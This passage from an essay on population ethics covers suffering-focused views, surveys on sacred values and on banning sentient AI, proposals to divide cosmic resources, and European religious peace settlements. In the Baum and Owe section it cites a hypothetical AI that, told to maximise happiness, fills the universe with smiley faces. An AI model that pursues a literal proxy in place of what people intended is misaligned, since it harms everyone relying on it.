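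If one life of agony were no worse than some number k of barely bad lives, then ten billion lives of agony would be no worse than ten billion times k barely bad lives. This contradicts the premise that ten billion lives of agony are worse than any number of barely bad lives. So one life of agony is also worse than any number of barely bad lives. Since enough barely bad lives outweigh any population of good lives, one life of agony also outweighs any such population.

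The argument assumes that any two populations can be ranked, that the rankings are consistent, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking. Mogensen does not claim that the conclusion is true. A total utilitarian would reject the premise about agony and accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of torture. Someone who cannot believe this could instead hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of barely bad ones. That would be a substantial claim about the actual world, because Mogensen thinks that vast numbers of wild animals, and the billions of chickens raised for meat, may have barely bad lives.

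### The empty world

The best-known objection to strict negative utilitarianism is that it implies anyone able to end all life at once ought to do so, since an empty world contains no suffering. R. N. Smart raised it in 1958, and many philosophers consider it decisive. The threshold view seems to have a similar problem, since somebody in the future will almost certainly have a life below the threshold. Saying that some populations cannot be ranked against others does not help much. Mogensen shows that even then, if the rest of his argument stands, ending all sentient life would be no worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however blissful the other lives were.

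Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarians can't consistently raise this objection, because their own theory would require killing everyone if they could be replaced with happier beings. This shows that the two theories share a problem, but it doesn't answer critics who reject both. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to avoid the problem by basing negative utilitarianism on needs and their frustration instead of on pleasure and pain, so that it no longer requires an end to sentient life.

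Mogensen replies that which outcome is better is a separate question from what people ought to do. His threshold view ranks populations but does not require anyone to bring about the best one. Someone can accept the ranking and still think that killing is wrong, or that there are strong reasons to preserve humanity unrelated to the sum of wellbeing. Vinding adds that, in practice, anyone who wants less suffering almost certainly needs a firm commitment to non-violence.

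This reply works better for uninhabited space than for the Earth. A group that leaves its own galaxies empty kills nobody, so the objection about destroying the world does not apply to it. But the group still believes that its neighbours' flourishing galaxies would be better empty too. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, argues that even people who are merely neutral about creating happy lives will find this conclusion hard to avoid. He thinks most versions of their neutrality give them moral reasons to favour an empty future population when they choose social policies.

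### What people say when asked

The main evidence on how ordinary people weigh happiness against suffering comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, mostly or entirely Americans. In one, participants imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some constantly feeling something like falling in love and the others something like torture. They said what percentage would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one.

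Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the researchers repeated the experiment with mild experiences that they described as exactly equal in intensity. The average fell to about 62%, and 37% of the 278 participants said 50% or 51% was enough. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people do weigh suffering somewhat more heavily, but that part of the original gap arose because participants imagined the suffering as more intense.

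These exchange rates range from 1.5 to 1 up to 3 to 1. In the example of 10²⁰ lives, good lives outnumber terrible ones 999,999 to 1, so by this standard the average participant would call that future excellent. Participants also did not share Narveson's neutrality. When asked to rate adding one person to a world of neutral lives, they judged adding a very happy person to be about as good as adding a very unhappy one was bad.

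People become much stricter about offsetting suffering with happiness when they imagine causing the suffering or undergoing it themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study in which 14 people could press a button to give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All of them refused, and all but one said that no number of happy people would change their mind. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes another pilot, in which 172 participants wanted about a hundred happy lives for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. It also reports that about 45% of 99 people in a survey by Tomasik would not accept a minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years. The samples are small, but the refusals resemble the threshold view. They also fit Mogensen's suggestion that people object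 to inflicting suffering more than to its existence.

In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to rate their preference between civilisations that differed only in population, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger).

| Choice | Everyone happy | Everyone unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
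| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

Participants' preference for more happy people weakened as the numbers grew and eventually reversed, while their preference for fewer unhappy people strengthened. The Center for Reducing Suffering infers that most people would prioritize preventing a vast miserable population over creating a vast happy one. It suspects that the gap widens at larger scales, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this. Some participants said they worried about overcrowding, even though the researchers had told them to assume there was none. That worry could explain why the preference for more happy people fell, even if participants' views on the value of happiness played no part.

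The Center also cites the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey*, which asked what a future civilisation should strive for. Roughly a third of 14,866 respondents ranked minimising suffering first. People who answer a survey about superintelligence may not resemble the general public. Someone can also rank this aim first without thinking that happiness counts for little.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* sets out the charge that these intuitions can't be trusted because evolution has skewed them. An animal loses more offspring from a deadly injury than it gains from one successful mating, so natural selection may have made us feel losses more strongly than is warranted. Selection could also have skewed our intuitions the other way, since a species whose members thought their lives not worth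 living would have left few descendants.

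## Purity, sacrilege and other objections not based on welfare

If the makers of a vast population could guarantee that nobody in it would ever suffer, someone with a suffering-focused view would have no objection left, but other people would. Many believers think that desecrating a holy place is wrong even if nobody ever finds out. Some people think that merging humans with machines would degrade human nature, however much the merged people enjoyed it. In the Book of Isaiah, the prophet mocks a man who cooks his dinner over half a log and prays to an idol carved from the other half. Isaiah condemns him for idolatry, though he harms nobody.

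People can object to spoiling wilderness in the same way. In 1973, the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every living thing he can, painlessly if need be. Many readers think he does wrong, although no human will be left to miss what he destroys. People who agree may also object if their neighbours strip an untouched planet for its metals.

Others object to making minds at all, for example because they believe only God may create them. On that view, a digital mind (one that runs on a computer and may be able to feel) is a sacrilege even if it enjoys every moment of its existence. Safeguards against suffering would not answer this objection, though they would answer most of an objection focused on suffering.

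### Wrongs without victims

In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with Koller and Dias (1993), tested whether people condemn acts they consider harmless. They interviewed 180 adults and 180 children in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre. The adults heard five stories. A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. A son breaks his promise to visit his dead mother's grave. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it.

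After each story, the interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether the person should be "stopped or punished in any way", and whether a country where people often did this had a bad custom. The table gives the percentages of adults, averaged across the five stories, who would stop or punish the person and who condemned the custom everywhere. The higher-status adults were all university students.

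| Adults | Stop or punish | Wrong in every country |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower status | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, higher status | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, lower status | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, higher status | 34% | 29% |
| Philadelphia, lower status | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, higher status | 19% | 14% |

The stricter participants do not seem to have been reacting to harm that the students missed. All six groups saw harm about equally often, and in 87% of cases the adults named no victim apart from the person who acted. When Haidt and colleagues kept only the answers of people who had called an act both harmless and offensive, the average share who would stop or punish it rose from 45% to 51%. However, participants may have suspected harm that they did not mention, and a punishment "in any way" could mean only a scolding.

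A few participants named victims the researchers had not expected. Some said the flag itself was harmed, and others said the dead mother's spirit was. So people who agree that only harm matters can still disagree about whom an act harms.

### Values that people refuse to sell

Someone who objects to a desecration may refuse to accept it for any payment. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for something ordinary, such as money. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, as when a doctor can save only one of two children.

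In the first experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and taboo ones, such as votes, body parts or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average outrage was 2.68 at the ordinary purchases and 4.48 at the taboo ones. Libertarians were hardly bothered by either. They reserved their anger for "moral busy bodies" who, as they saw it, invent injuries to third parties to justify new rules.

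In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars either on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and salaries. The table shows their average outrage at his decision, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Director's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spent the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

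Participants thought worse of the director for hesitating even when he saved the boy, but they thought better of him for hesitating when he had to choose between two dying children. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a violation of a sacred value once someone presents it as a routine or tragic trade-off. For example, the director might have met less outrage if he had said that the hospital's equipment might also save children.

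*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys in the West Bank and Gaza of 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises they were asked about. The researchers called people moral absolutists if they rejected a compromise no matter how much their people would gain from it. By this measure, 46% of settlers were absolutists about giving up land, 54% of students about Jerusalem and the right of return, and about 80% of refugees about the right of return.

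Each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the first version given to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and there would be two states. The second added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third included no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

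An added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who were not absolutists, as economists would expect, but increased both among absolutists. In some versions the benefit was a life free from war and terrorism rather than money. Absolutist refugees reacted to the added benefit in the same way as absolutist settlers and students.

Absolutists were less hostile when the other side gave up something sacred too. Among Palestinian students, such a concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Among settlers, it cut the odds of strong support for a violent response by about three quarters. The participants did not think these concessions made the deals more likely to succeed, so the gesture itself probably moved them. But the deals were hypothetical, and what people tell an interviewer about violence is weak evidence of what they would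 do or how they would vote.

Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, list studies that found the same effect in other disputes, over Iran's nuclear programme, Islamic law in Indonesia, and Kashmir and the Babri mosque in India. They also describe decisions about sacred values as insensitive to quantity. For instance, when people think a sacred value requires violence, the number of hostages the violence might rescue makes little difference to their support for it.

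If a believer's objection to digital minds doesn't depend on how many there are, the first one does nearly all the damage, and another billion hardly matter. He would then do better with a lottery for all the resources than with a division of them, as would anyone for whom the smallest amount is a catastrophe. He would also gain almost nothing if his neighbours agreed to make half as many.

But refusing money does not prove that someone's damage curve has this shape. Sheikh and colleagues asked 1,200 Palestinians to rank eight values, most of which large majorities considered sacred, and participants ranked some above others. Ginges and colleagues likewise deny that sacred values are infinitely valuable, because people weigh them against each other when they conflict. A believer might refuse any sum of money to allow a single digital mind and still consider a million of them a much greater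 sacrilege.

### Support for banning sentient AI

In a 2021 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, about 58% of American respondents said they would back a worldwide ban on developing sentient robots or AIs. The institute reports that the median prediction of 35 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had been about 24%. The survey is called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS).

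Support has since grown. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) gives 62% for 2023 and 66% for late 2024, excluding people with no opinion. The late 2024 figure comes from a survey of 1,099 adults chosen to match the US population. In another sample of 1,510 adults, recruited through the online platform Prolific, support in 2024 was 57%. The Prolific sample was more educated and less religious, but the researchers found that differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the gap between the two samples' attitudes. The institute ran another wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

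People's answers to this question don't show their reasons. Someone might support the ban because the minds could suffer, because they could threaten humans, or because nobody should make minds. Only the last objection would remain if the minds were content and harmless. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes an earlier survey with a little more evidence of concern about human nature itself. In it, 72% supported a global ban on developing robot-human hybrids and 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers. Those answers could also reflect fear of the consequences.

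Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, opposes building AI that merely seems conscious. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), he argues that within two or three years developers could combine fluent language, long memory, apparent goals and claims of inner experience into a system that people would take for a conscious being. He sees no evidence that today's systems are conscious, but he expects many users to believe they are and to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He thinks this would deepen political divisions, make vulnerable people more dependent on their machines, and draw concern away from humans and animals. He also notes reports that some people already believe their AI is God.

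Suleyman wants companies to agree not to build such a system, since nobody would build one by accident. He thinks their products should not claim to have feelings or to suffer, and should regularly remind users that they are machines. He says we should build AI "for people; not to be a person".

Most of Suleyman's argument is about the harm that seemingly conscious machines could do to humans, whether or not the machines are conscious. If a neighbouring community built such machines for its own members, nearly all the harms he describes would fall on that community. Others would need to worry only if the machines, or the campaigns for their rights, crossed the border. Someone who believes that making minds is sacrilege would object to the neighbours' machines even if they never left, but only if they really were minds. Suleyman comes closer to that kind of objection when he declares that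 AIs "cannot be people – or moral beings", as if no design could change this.

If Suleyman is wrong about consciousness, a company that followed his proposal and trained its systems never to say they suffer would remove one of the few signs by which anyone might notice that they did. Suleyman could answer that such statements are poor evidence anyway, because a system trained on human writing will produce them whether or not it feels anything.

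### Harm, offence and the law

Even if objections to harmless acts are common, it does not follow that they should restrict what others do. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued for the harm principle, which holds that a society may use force against one of its members only to prevent harm to others. Mill imagined a country whose Muslim majority bans eating pork. He accepted that their disgust was sincere and religious, but thought that the public had no business interfering with personal tastes. He compared the offence people take at someone else's opinions to a thief's desire for a purse, which does not count equally with the owner's desire to keep it.

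A religious community might consider all digital minds a sacrilege while its neighbours plan to fill their own share of resources with contented ones. Mill's principle gives the community no right to stop them. That would change if the minds suffered, since Mill did not limit his concern to humans and supported laws against cruelty to animals. The principle therefore protects the neighbours only if the digital beings they create are doing well or have no minds.

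In 1957, a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between consenting adults. The judge Patrick Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture that a shared morality holds a society together, so society may use the law to protect it, much as it protects itself against treason. He thought the law should step in when a practice would cause an ordinary juryman disgust and indignation rather than just dislike.

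Devlin's argument would let the religious community ban digital minds among its own members, including those who wanted them. It gives much weaker support for banning the neighbours' digital minds, because the neighbours have their own morality and the community could hold together while they followed it. To justify the wider ban, the community would have to show that both groups form one society, or that its own members would lose their faith if they knew what the neighbours were doing.

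The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had no evidence that private vice makes societies collapse. He compared the claim to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes, and argued that a society's morality can change without the society falling apart. In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), Hart also argued that if the law protected people from the distress of merely knowing that others do what they think wrong, everyone would be free to do only what nobody seriously minded.

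The community could reply that Hart has answered the wrong complaint. Its members think the minds would be a sacrilege even if no one in the community had ever heard of them, so relief from distress isn't what they want. Joel Feinberg discussed such claims in *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988). As Haidt and colleagues note, he called laws meant to prevent the mere existence of sinful acts "legal moralism". Feinberg accepted that some victimless acts may be real evils, which he called "free-floating", but he thought they almost never justify taking away someone's freedom.

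On Feinberg's view, the community could be correct that its neighbours are doing something evil and still have no right to stop them. But he was writing about what a state may punish, and his examples are mostly small, like mistreating a corpse. He reaches his conclusion by weighing the evil against personal freedom. Someone who accepts that method could think that a billion galaxies of sacrilege outweigh the freedom to commit it, and Feinberg would then have to argue that the evil is smaller than it looks.

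### Preferences about other people's lives

Mill, Hart and Feinberg ask when anyone may use force. A softer approach asks whether the community's wishes should count at all when people add up everyone's preferences or negotiate a settlement. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, about what one has or does oneself, from external preferences, about what others have or do. He imagines a town deciding whether to build a swimming pool or a theatre. Some residents who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes or think the theatre immoral. If the town counts their wishes too, each swimmer in effect gets extra votes, and theatregoers lose out because others disapprove of how they live. Amartya Sen had shown in 1970 that preferences of this kind can make it impossible to respect both private choices and unanimous wishes.

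Dworkin would not count external preferences, and the community's wish that its neighbours make no digital minds is plainly external. The community would then keep its own share free of digital minds, but its members could not ask for compensation for what happens elsewhere, since on this accounting they have lost nothing.

The economist John Harsanyi at first excluded only antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued in a 1977 essay that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, so it can't require anyone to help satisfy ill will. On this view, the community's objection counts if its members wish their neighbours well and sincerely believe that those neighbours are endangering their own souls, but not if they simply hate them. In practice the two motives are hard to tell apart, and people motivated by hatred have a reason to present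 it as piety so that it counts.

If the community's preferences do count, their weight depends on how many people hold them and how strongly. The preferences of a large and devout community could then outweigh those of a small group that wanted a few digital minds. They would be less likely to outweigh those of a vast population of contented digital minds, if those minds' wish to go on living also counts.

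### The distant slave

Dworkin's distinction seems to exclude too much. An abolitionist who has never met a slave also has a preference about how other people live, and so does an animal advocate who objects to her neighbour's chicken sheds. If the community's horror at digital minds does not count because it concerns other people's affairs, it is hard to see why the abolitionist's horror at slavery should count.

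Dworkin's defenders can answer that slaves have a personal preference to be free, and any fair count gives it full weight. Counting the abolitionist's preference too would only count the slaves' interests twice, and a slave whom no outsider cared about would have just as strong a claim as one with many sympathisers. The abolitionist still matters, because she can point out that someone has left the slaves out. The same goes for the chickens, as long as their interests count directly. If only humans count, however, the chickens' interests enter the count only through the advocate's preference, so leaving out her preference leaves them out too.

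The answer also separates the suffering-focused critic of a vast population from the religious one. The suffering-focused critic can say that she is only reporting a claim the minds themselves have. A believer who condemns contented minds has no such victim. If he says that God is wronged, or that a mind is wronged by being made at all, his neighbours will reply that they believe in neither wrong. Whether his objection counts then depends on who can be a victim, which is part of what the two views disagree about. The same question arises with the flag and the mother's spirit in Haidt's interviews.

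There may be no clean way to separate preferences about other people from the rest. Graham (2000), in *Are All Preferences Nosy?*, argues that rights and intentions alone cannot justify excluding "nosy" preferences. One must also appeal to the consequences of acting on them, but some of what makes them objectionable is then also true of every other preference. Graham also thinks that the steps needed to make an action possible matter morally, as well as its consequences. Even a seemingly personal taste for chicken, for instance, can be satisfied only if somebody raises and kills a chicken. Similarly, the neighbours' wish to fill their share with digital minds can be satisfied only if everyone else leaves that share to them.

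If Graham is right, the neighbours cannot dismiss the community's objection just because it concerns what they do. They would have to say what is wrong with the objection itself, for example that there is no God to offend or that he would not mind. This puts the community in a stronger position than Dworkin's approach does, but does not entitle the community to win.

None of these filters helps a single person who is unsure what is right. Suppose J, the donor who divides her money by her credence in each view, has 10% credence that making minds is a sacrilege, and a research group asks her to fund making some. She isn't adding up other people's wishes, so she has no external preferences to exclude. To ignore the 10%, she would have to treat the view as false, but she doesn't know whether it is.

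## Separate territories and what they settle

The simplest remedy for a moral externality is distance. If the believers who condemn digital minds lived in one group of galaxies and the people who make them lived in another, neither group would have to see or govern the other.

In the most hopeful version of this idea, people with ordinary values keep the Milky Way and total utilitarians take every other galaxy. Neither side gives up much of what it wanted, and Forethought thinks they might agree to this even if one side were a small minority.

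The division works because the two groups want different things. Some people might care especially about our own solar system, or about having resources soon, while others don't mind where or when they get them. Two linear views that give the distant future full weight are harder to satisfy together, because people on both sides want every galaxy. People whose views look alike can also be poor trading partners. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about spiritual worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because no single act worships both gods. Annie and Bob could still take half the galaxies each, but whether Annie could accept that depends on whether she considers Bob's worship pointless or idolatrous.

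### Stratified Utopia

Cleo Nardo develops the idea in the essay *Stratified Utopia*, which distinguishes mundane values, such as raising children and going to parties, from exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing. People can satisfy mundane values with modest resources close to home, but exotic values can absorb any amount of resources anywhere. Nardo therefore pictures space in concentric layers around Earth. On Earth, people drive to ordinary jobs in a world without factory farms or extreme poverty. Further out live people who last for centuries, then people with mechanical bodies, then people in simulated worlds. The outermost layers might hold vast numbers of tiny minds in constant bliss, or matter arranged to suit some ideal, with nobody to feel anything.

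Nardo finds this attractive partly because of a "Nothing-To-Mourn Principle", on which nobody who imagines the best future should find that they mourn a loss. But Nardo gives such a future only about a 5% chance, from rough probabilities for four premises:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care most about them | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens | 50% |
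| They still want different resources at that point | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

Multiplying the figures gives 5.06%, which is right only if each figure is conditional on the premises above it. Nardo suggests several ways the later premises could fail. People with modest wants might tell a superintelligent AI to make them as rich as possible, and so compete for distant stars. Agreements made today might not bind anyone in the far future.

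A footnote to the essay gives an example in which holders of mundane values score all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and holders of exotic values score them the other way round. Each side gets 50.5 if it takes half of the nearby resources and half of the distant ones, but 100 if it takes all the resources it values more.

So far, neither side in this example minds what the other does. Suppose instead that the mundane side sees the exotic use of the distant galaxies as terrible, and scores it at −300 if it fills all of them and −150 if it fills half. Under complete separation, the mundane side ends at −200. Under the cruder division into halves, it ends at about −100, because it holds half of the distant galaxies and can keep them out of use. Complete separation is better for the mundane side only if it scores the exotic use of all the distant galaxies no worse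 than −99.

One commenter on the essay objected that some people's ideal worlds are "mutually net negative". The commenter thought, for example, that someone who sees the natural world as a pit of suffering could not compromise with someone who thinks life in an environment run entirely by AI would be a kind of torture.

Nardo replied that the argument depends only on the values people actually hold. People who object to suffering in nature, such as Tomasik, usually care about quantity, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about the Earth. Nardo had no good answer for someone who cared only that no suffering existed on Earth, but thought such people were rare. The commenter responded that some people share Tomasik's view and others value wild nature for its own sake, so somebody will lose out in any future.

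Nardo's reply explains why such people need not fight over the Earth, but it doesn't help someone who objects to what happens in the distant galaxies. A person who cares about the quantity of suffering will object to that most of all, because the largest populations would be there. He would have little to complain about if the distant minds really did live in constant bliss, but the division lets whoever owns a galaxy decide how the minds there are treated.

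Nardo thinks disputes over holy places are a more common problem. Some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple were never rebuilt on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Offering either side a billion galaxies does not help, because a replica elsewhere would not be the original site.

### Preserving the Earth and converting the rest

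Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, reach a similar plan from a different starting point. They imagine a genie that will rearrange the reachable universe however humanity asks. Some people would ask it to turn everything into whatever has the most moral value, which would probably mean replacing humans with something better. Others would want to preserve humans and other life on Earth. Baum and Owe propose preserving the Earth and its surroundings, and optimising the rest. Even if the preserved part included the whole Milky Way, the optimisers would still get almost everything. The preservers would give up the chance to spread further, but humanity has so far sent only five probes towards interstellar space.

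Baum and Owe also recommend the plan as a way to avoid war and as insurance against mistakes. In their example, people tell an AI to maximise happiness and it instead fills the universe with smiley faces. The smiley faces might be worth nothing, but the Earth would still be there. This insurance depends on failure leaving the other galaxies worthless rather than terrible. If the AI filled them with minds in pain, then on a linear view that counts suffering, preserving one planet would do far too little good to make up for it.

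Baum and Owe argue that a compromise is fair because no participant has to accept something they object to. But they discuss people who would object because they think the whole cosmos should stay roughly as it is. The philosopher Holmes Rolston, for example, sees value in natural processes even on lifeless worlds. For someone who agrees with him, keeping the Milky Way untouched while machines rebuild billions of other galaxies preserves almost nothing.

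Baum and Owe doubt that the cosmos is worth preserving as it is. They find it almost unthinkable that turning the Earth into a dead planet would be good, and infer that turning dead planets into Earths would be. That is a reason to think the preservationist is wrong, but it does not make the division any better by his standards. Their proposal to scatter reserves through the optimised region, around places of special significance, does more for him. If some places matter to him much more than others, a few well-chosen reserves could save a good part of what he cares about.

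### What distance removes

How much distance helps depends on what the objector is complaining about.

| Complaint about a neighbour | Does distance end it? |
|---|---|
| His smoke, noise or diseases cross the border | Yes, if he is far enough away |
| He wants the place that I want | Only if one of us will accept a different place |
| His way of life tempts or unsettles my community | Yes, if news and visitors stop too |
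| What he does is terrible wherever he does it | No |

Nardo would add firewalls to deal with the third complaint. These would stop information from the outer layers reaching the inner ones, so that people inside could still find ordinary life meaningful and nobody from outside could tempt them with trades or arguments. Nardo worries that this is unjust to the people inside, who would lead worse lives without knowing that better ones existed, and suggests moving them outwards when they die, if they would approve of this on reflection.

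For a person with the fourth complaint, a firewall is like the pill that would make the animal advocate forget her neighbour's chicken sheds, except that it would also stop her from doing anything about them.

### Religious settlements in Europe

In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, European rulers divided territory between people who thought each other's religion led to hell. The table lists the terms of three settlements and of the edict with which Louis XIV of France revoked one of them.

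| Settlement | Who chose the public faith | Who could leave | Private worship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augsburg, 1555 | Each ruler, for his own territory | Dissenters, after paying a fee, but serfs only if their lord agreed | No general protection |
| Nantes, 1598 | The king, who allowed Protestant services in certain places | Dissenters could stay | Protected |
| Westphalia, 1648 | Each ruler, but subjects kept the worship they had in 1624 | Dissenters, including serfs, with at least three years' notice | Protected for Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists in most of the Empire |
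| Revocation of Nantes, 1685 | The king, who allowed only Catholicism | Pastors had to leave, and other Protestants were forbidden to | Banned |

The Peace of Augsburg applied to the Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred mostly German territories whose rulers had fought two wars over religion in the previous ten years. *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, in German History in Documents and Images, commits Catholic and Lutheran rulers not to attack one another over religion. It excludes everyone else, such as Calvinists. In free cities where both faiths already had congregations, both could continue.

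Later lawyers summed up the arrangement as *cuius regio, eius religio*, meaning whoever rules the land determines its religion. The historian David Luebke, who translated the University of Oregon's *Resolution of the Imperial Diet of Augsburg, 1555 [Excerpts]*, points out that the arrangement gave no toleration to individuals. A Lutheran with a Catholic prince had to conform or emigrate. Serfs depended on their lord's goodwill even to emigrate, according to German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi des Augsburger Religionsfriedens (1555)*.

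One clause bears directly on moral externalities. It barred a ruler from pressing another ruler's subjects to change their religion and from protecting them against their own lord. The two English translations differ on whether it forbade him to "induce" them to convert or only to "force" them, but both rule out protection. A Catholic prince who believed that his Lutheran neighbour was leading thousands of souls to hell was not allowed to intervene, even if some of the neighbour's subjects begged for help.

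The peace held for 63 years. The quarrels that weakened it were largely about places that both sides wanted. Many bishops were also territorial rulers, and the two sides could not agree on what should happen when a bishop became a Protestant. Ferdinand, who was negotiating for his brother the emperor, decreed that a bishop who converted must give up his office and its income. The archbishop of Cologne converted in 1582 and tried to keep his territory, which started a war that he lost. In 1607 a dispute over Catholic processions in the mixed city of Donauwörth ended with the Duke of Bavaria occupying the city. Calvinism also spread among the princes, although the peace did not cover it.

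### Nantes and its revocation

France had a single king, so Henry IV, a Protestant who had converted to Catholicism, had to separate the two religions within one kingdom. According to Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes (1598)*, his edict let priests say mass throughout the kingdom again, and Protestants paid them tithes. Protestants could hold public services only in specified places, but they gained access to public office and equal rights in education. Infoplease's *Nantes, Edict of* adds that they got special courts with judges of both faiths and kept control of about 200 towns.

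Pope Clement VIII is said to have protested, "This crucifies me". Protestant services in France physically harmed no one in Rome. His loss was a moral externality, unless he was thinking of the income and influence the Church might lose.

The settlement's weak point was its guarantees. According to History of War's *Edict of Nantes, 13 April 1598*, the law courts registered most of the articles, and the king could repeal those only through the same courts. The military terms were in separate royal decrees that the king could withdraw whenever he liked. Louis XIII withdrew them in 1629, after a last religious civil war, and French Protestants afterwards depended on the king's goodwill.

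In 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes. Musée protestant's *The Edict of Fontainebleau* reports that he declared it had "become useless" because most Protestants had converted. He did not mention that his soldiers had been forcing conversions by lodging in Protestant homes and mistreating the families. According to the excerpts published by Fordham University, Protestants could not meet for worship in any private house, and nobles could not hold services on their own estates. Pastors who refused to convert had to leave the country within a fortnight or be sent to the galleys. Perhaps 200,000 other Protestants fled despite the ban on leaving, and several Protestant rulers welcomed them.

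### Westphalia

The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War, which had begun in 1618. It renewed the terms of Augsburg and extended them to Calvinists, but took away much of each ruler's power over his subjects' religion. Congregations that had worshipped in a territory in 1624 could continue to do so, even if the ruler later changed his own faith. When the Elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to win the Polish crown, Saxony stayed Lutheran. Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists who had no such right from 1624 could still pray at home and attend services across the border, unless their ruler made them emigrate.

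The Habsburg emperors kept most of their own lands outside these rules, and other faiths still had no protection. Not every ruler obeyed them, either. In 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg began to expel some 20,000 Protestants, many without the notice the rules required. Protestant rulers protested and Prussia took in most of the refugees, but nobody went to war for them.

The treaties of Westphalia restricted what princes could do to their own subjects, and made France and Sweden guarantors with a right to step in if someone broke the terms. The political scientist Andreas Osiander argued in 2001 that the familiar account in international relations, in which Westphalia created a system of sovereign states that left one another's internal affairs alone, is largely a myth from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. If he is right, Westphalia is weak evidence that separation is enough, since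 the settlement combined separate territories with common rules inside them.

Historians also disagree about how badly Augsburg failed. Peter Wilson argues that the Thirty Years' War was mainly a struggle over the Empire's constitution rather than religion, and that the religious division had been working fairly well before a political crisis overwhelmed it. Others give religion a much larger part in causing the war.

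### Why rulers stopped fighting heresy abroad

One explanation is exhaustion. In 1555 Ferdinand and the princes wrote that they wanted to save the nation from "imminent, final ruin". The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth of the Empire's population, which gave everyone a strong reason to stop. But exhaustion fades as new generations grow up. Most of the men who went to war in 1618 had been born after Augsburg, and Louis XIV was born forty years after the Edict of Nantes.

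The treaties give little support to another explanation, that people had stopped believing that heresy was so terrible or that rulers had a duty to suppress it. The rulers at Augsburg described their peace as temporary until Christians reunited, and those at Westphalia still hoped for reunion. The most famous arguments for toleration, by John Locke and Pierre Bayle, appeared in the 1680s, too late to explain either settlement.

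In *Divided by Faith* (2007), the historian Benjamin Kaplan argues that people of different faiths lived together through practical arrangements long before most of them approved of toleration in principle. In Dutch cities, Catholics worshipped in churches hidden behind the fronts of ordinary houses. Their neighbours usually knew, but the authorities left them alone as long as the building did not look like a church from the street. This suggests that many Protestants minded the public display of Catholic worship more than the worship itself. For them, hiding it could serve the same purpose as distance, but it would not have helped a neighbour who cared only about the souls of the people inside.

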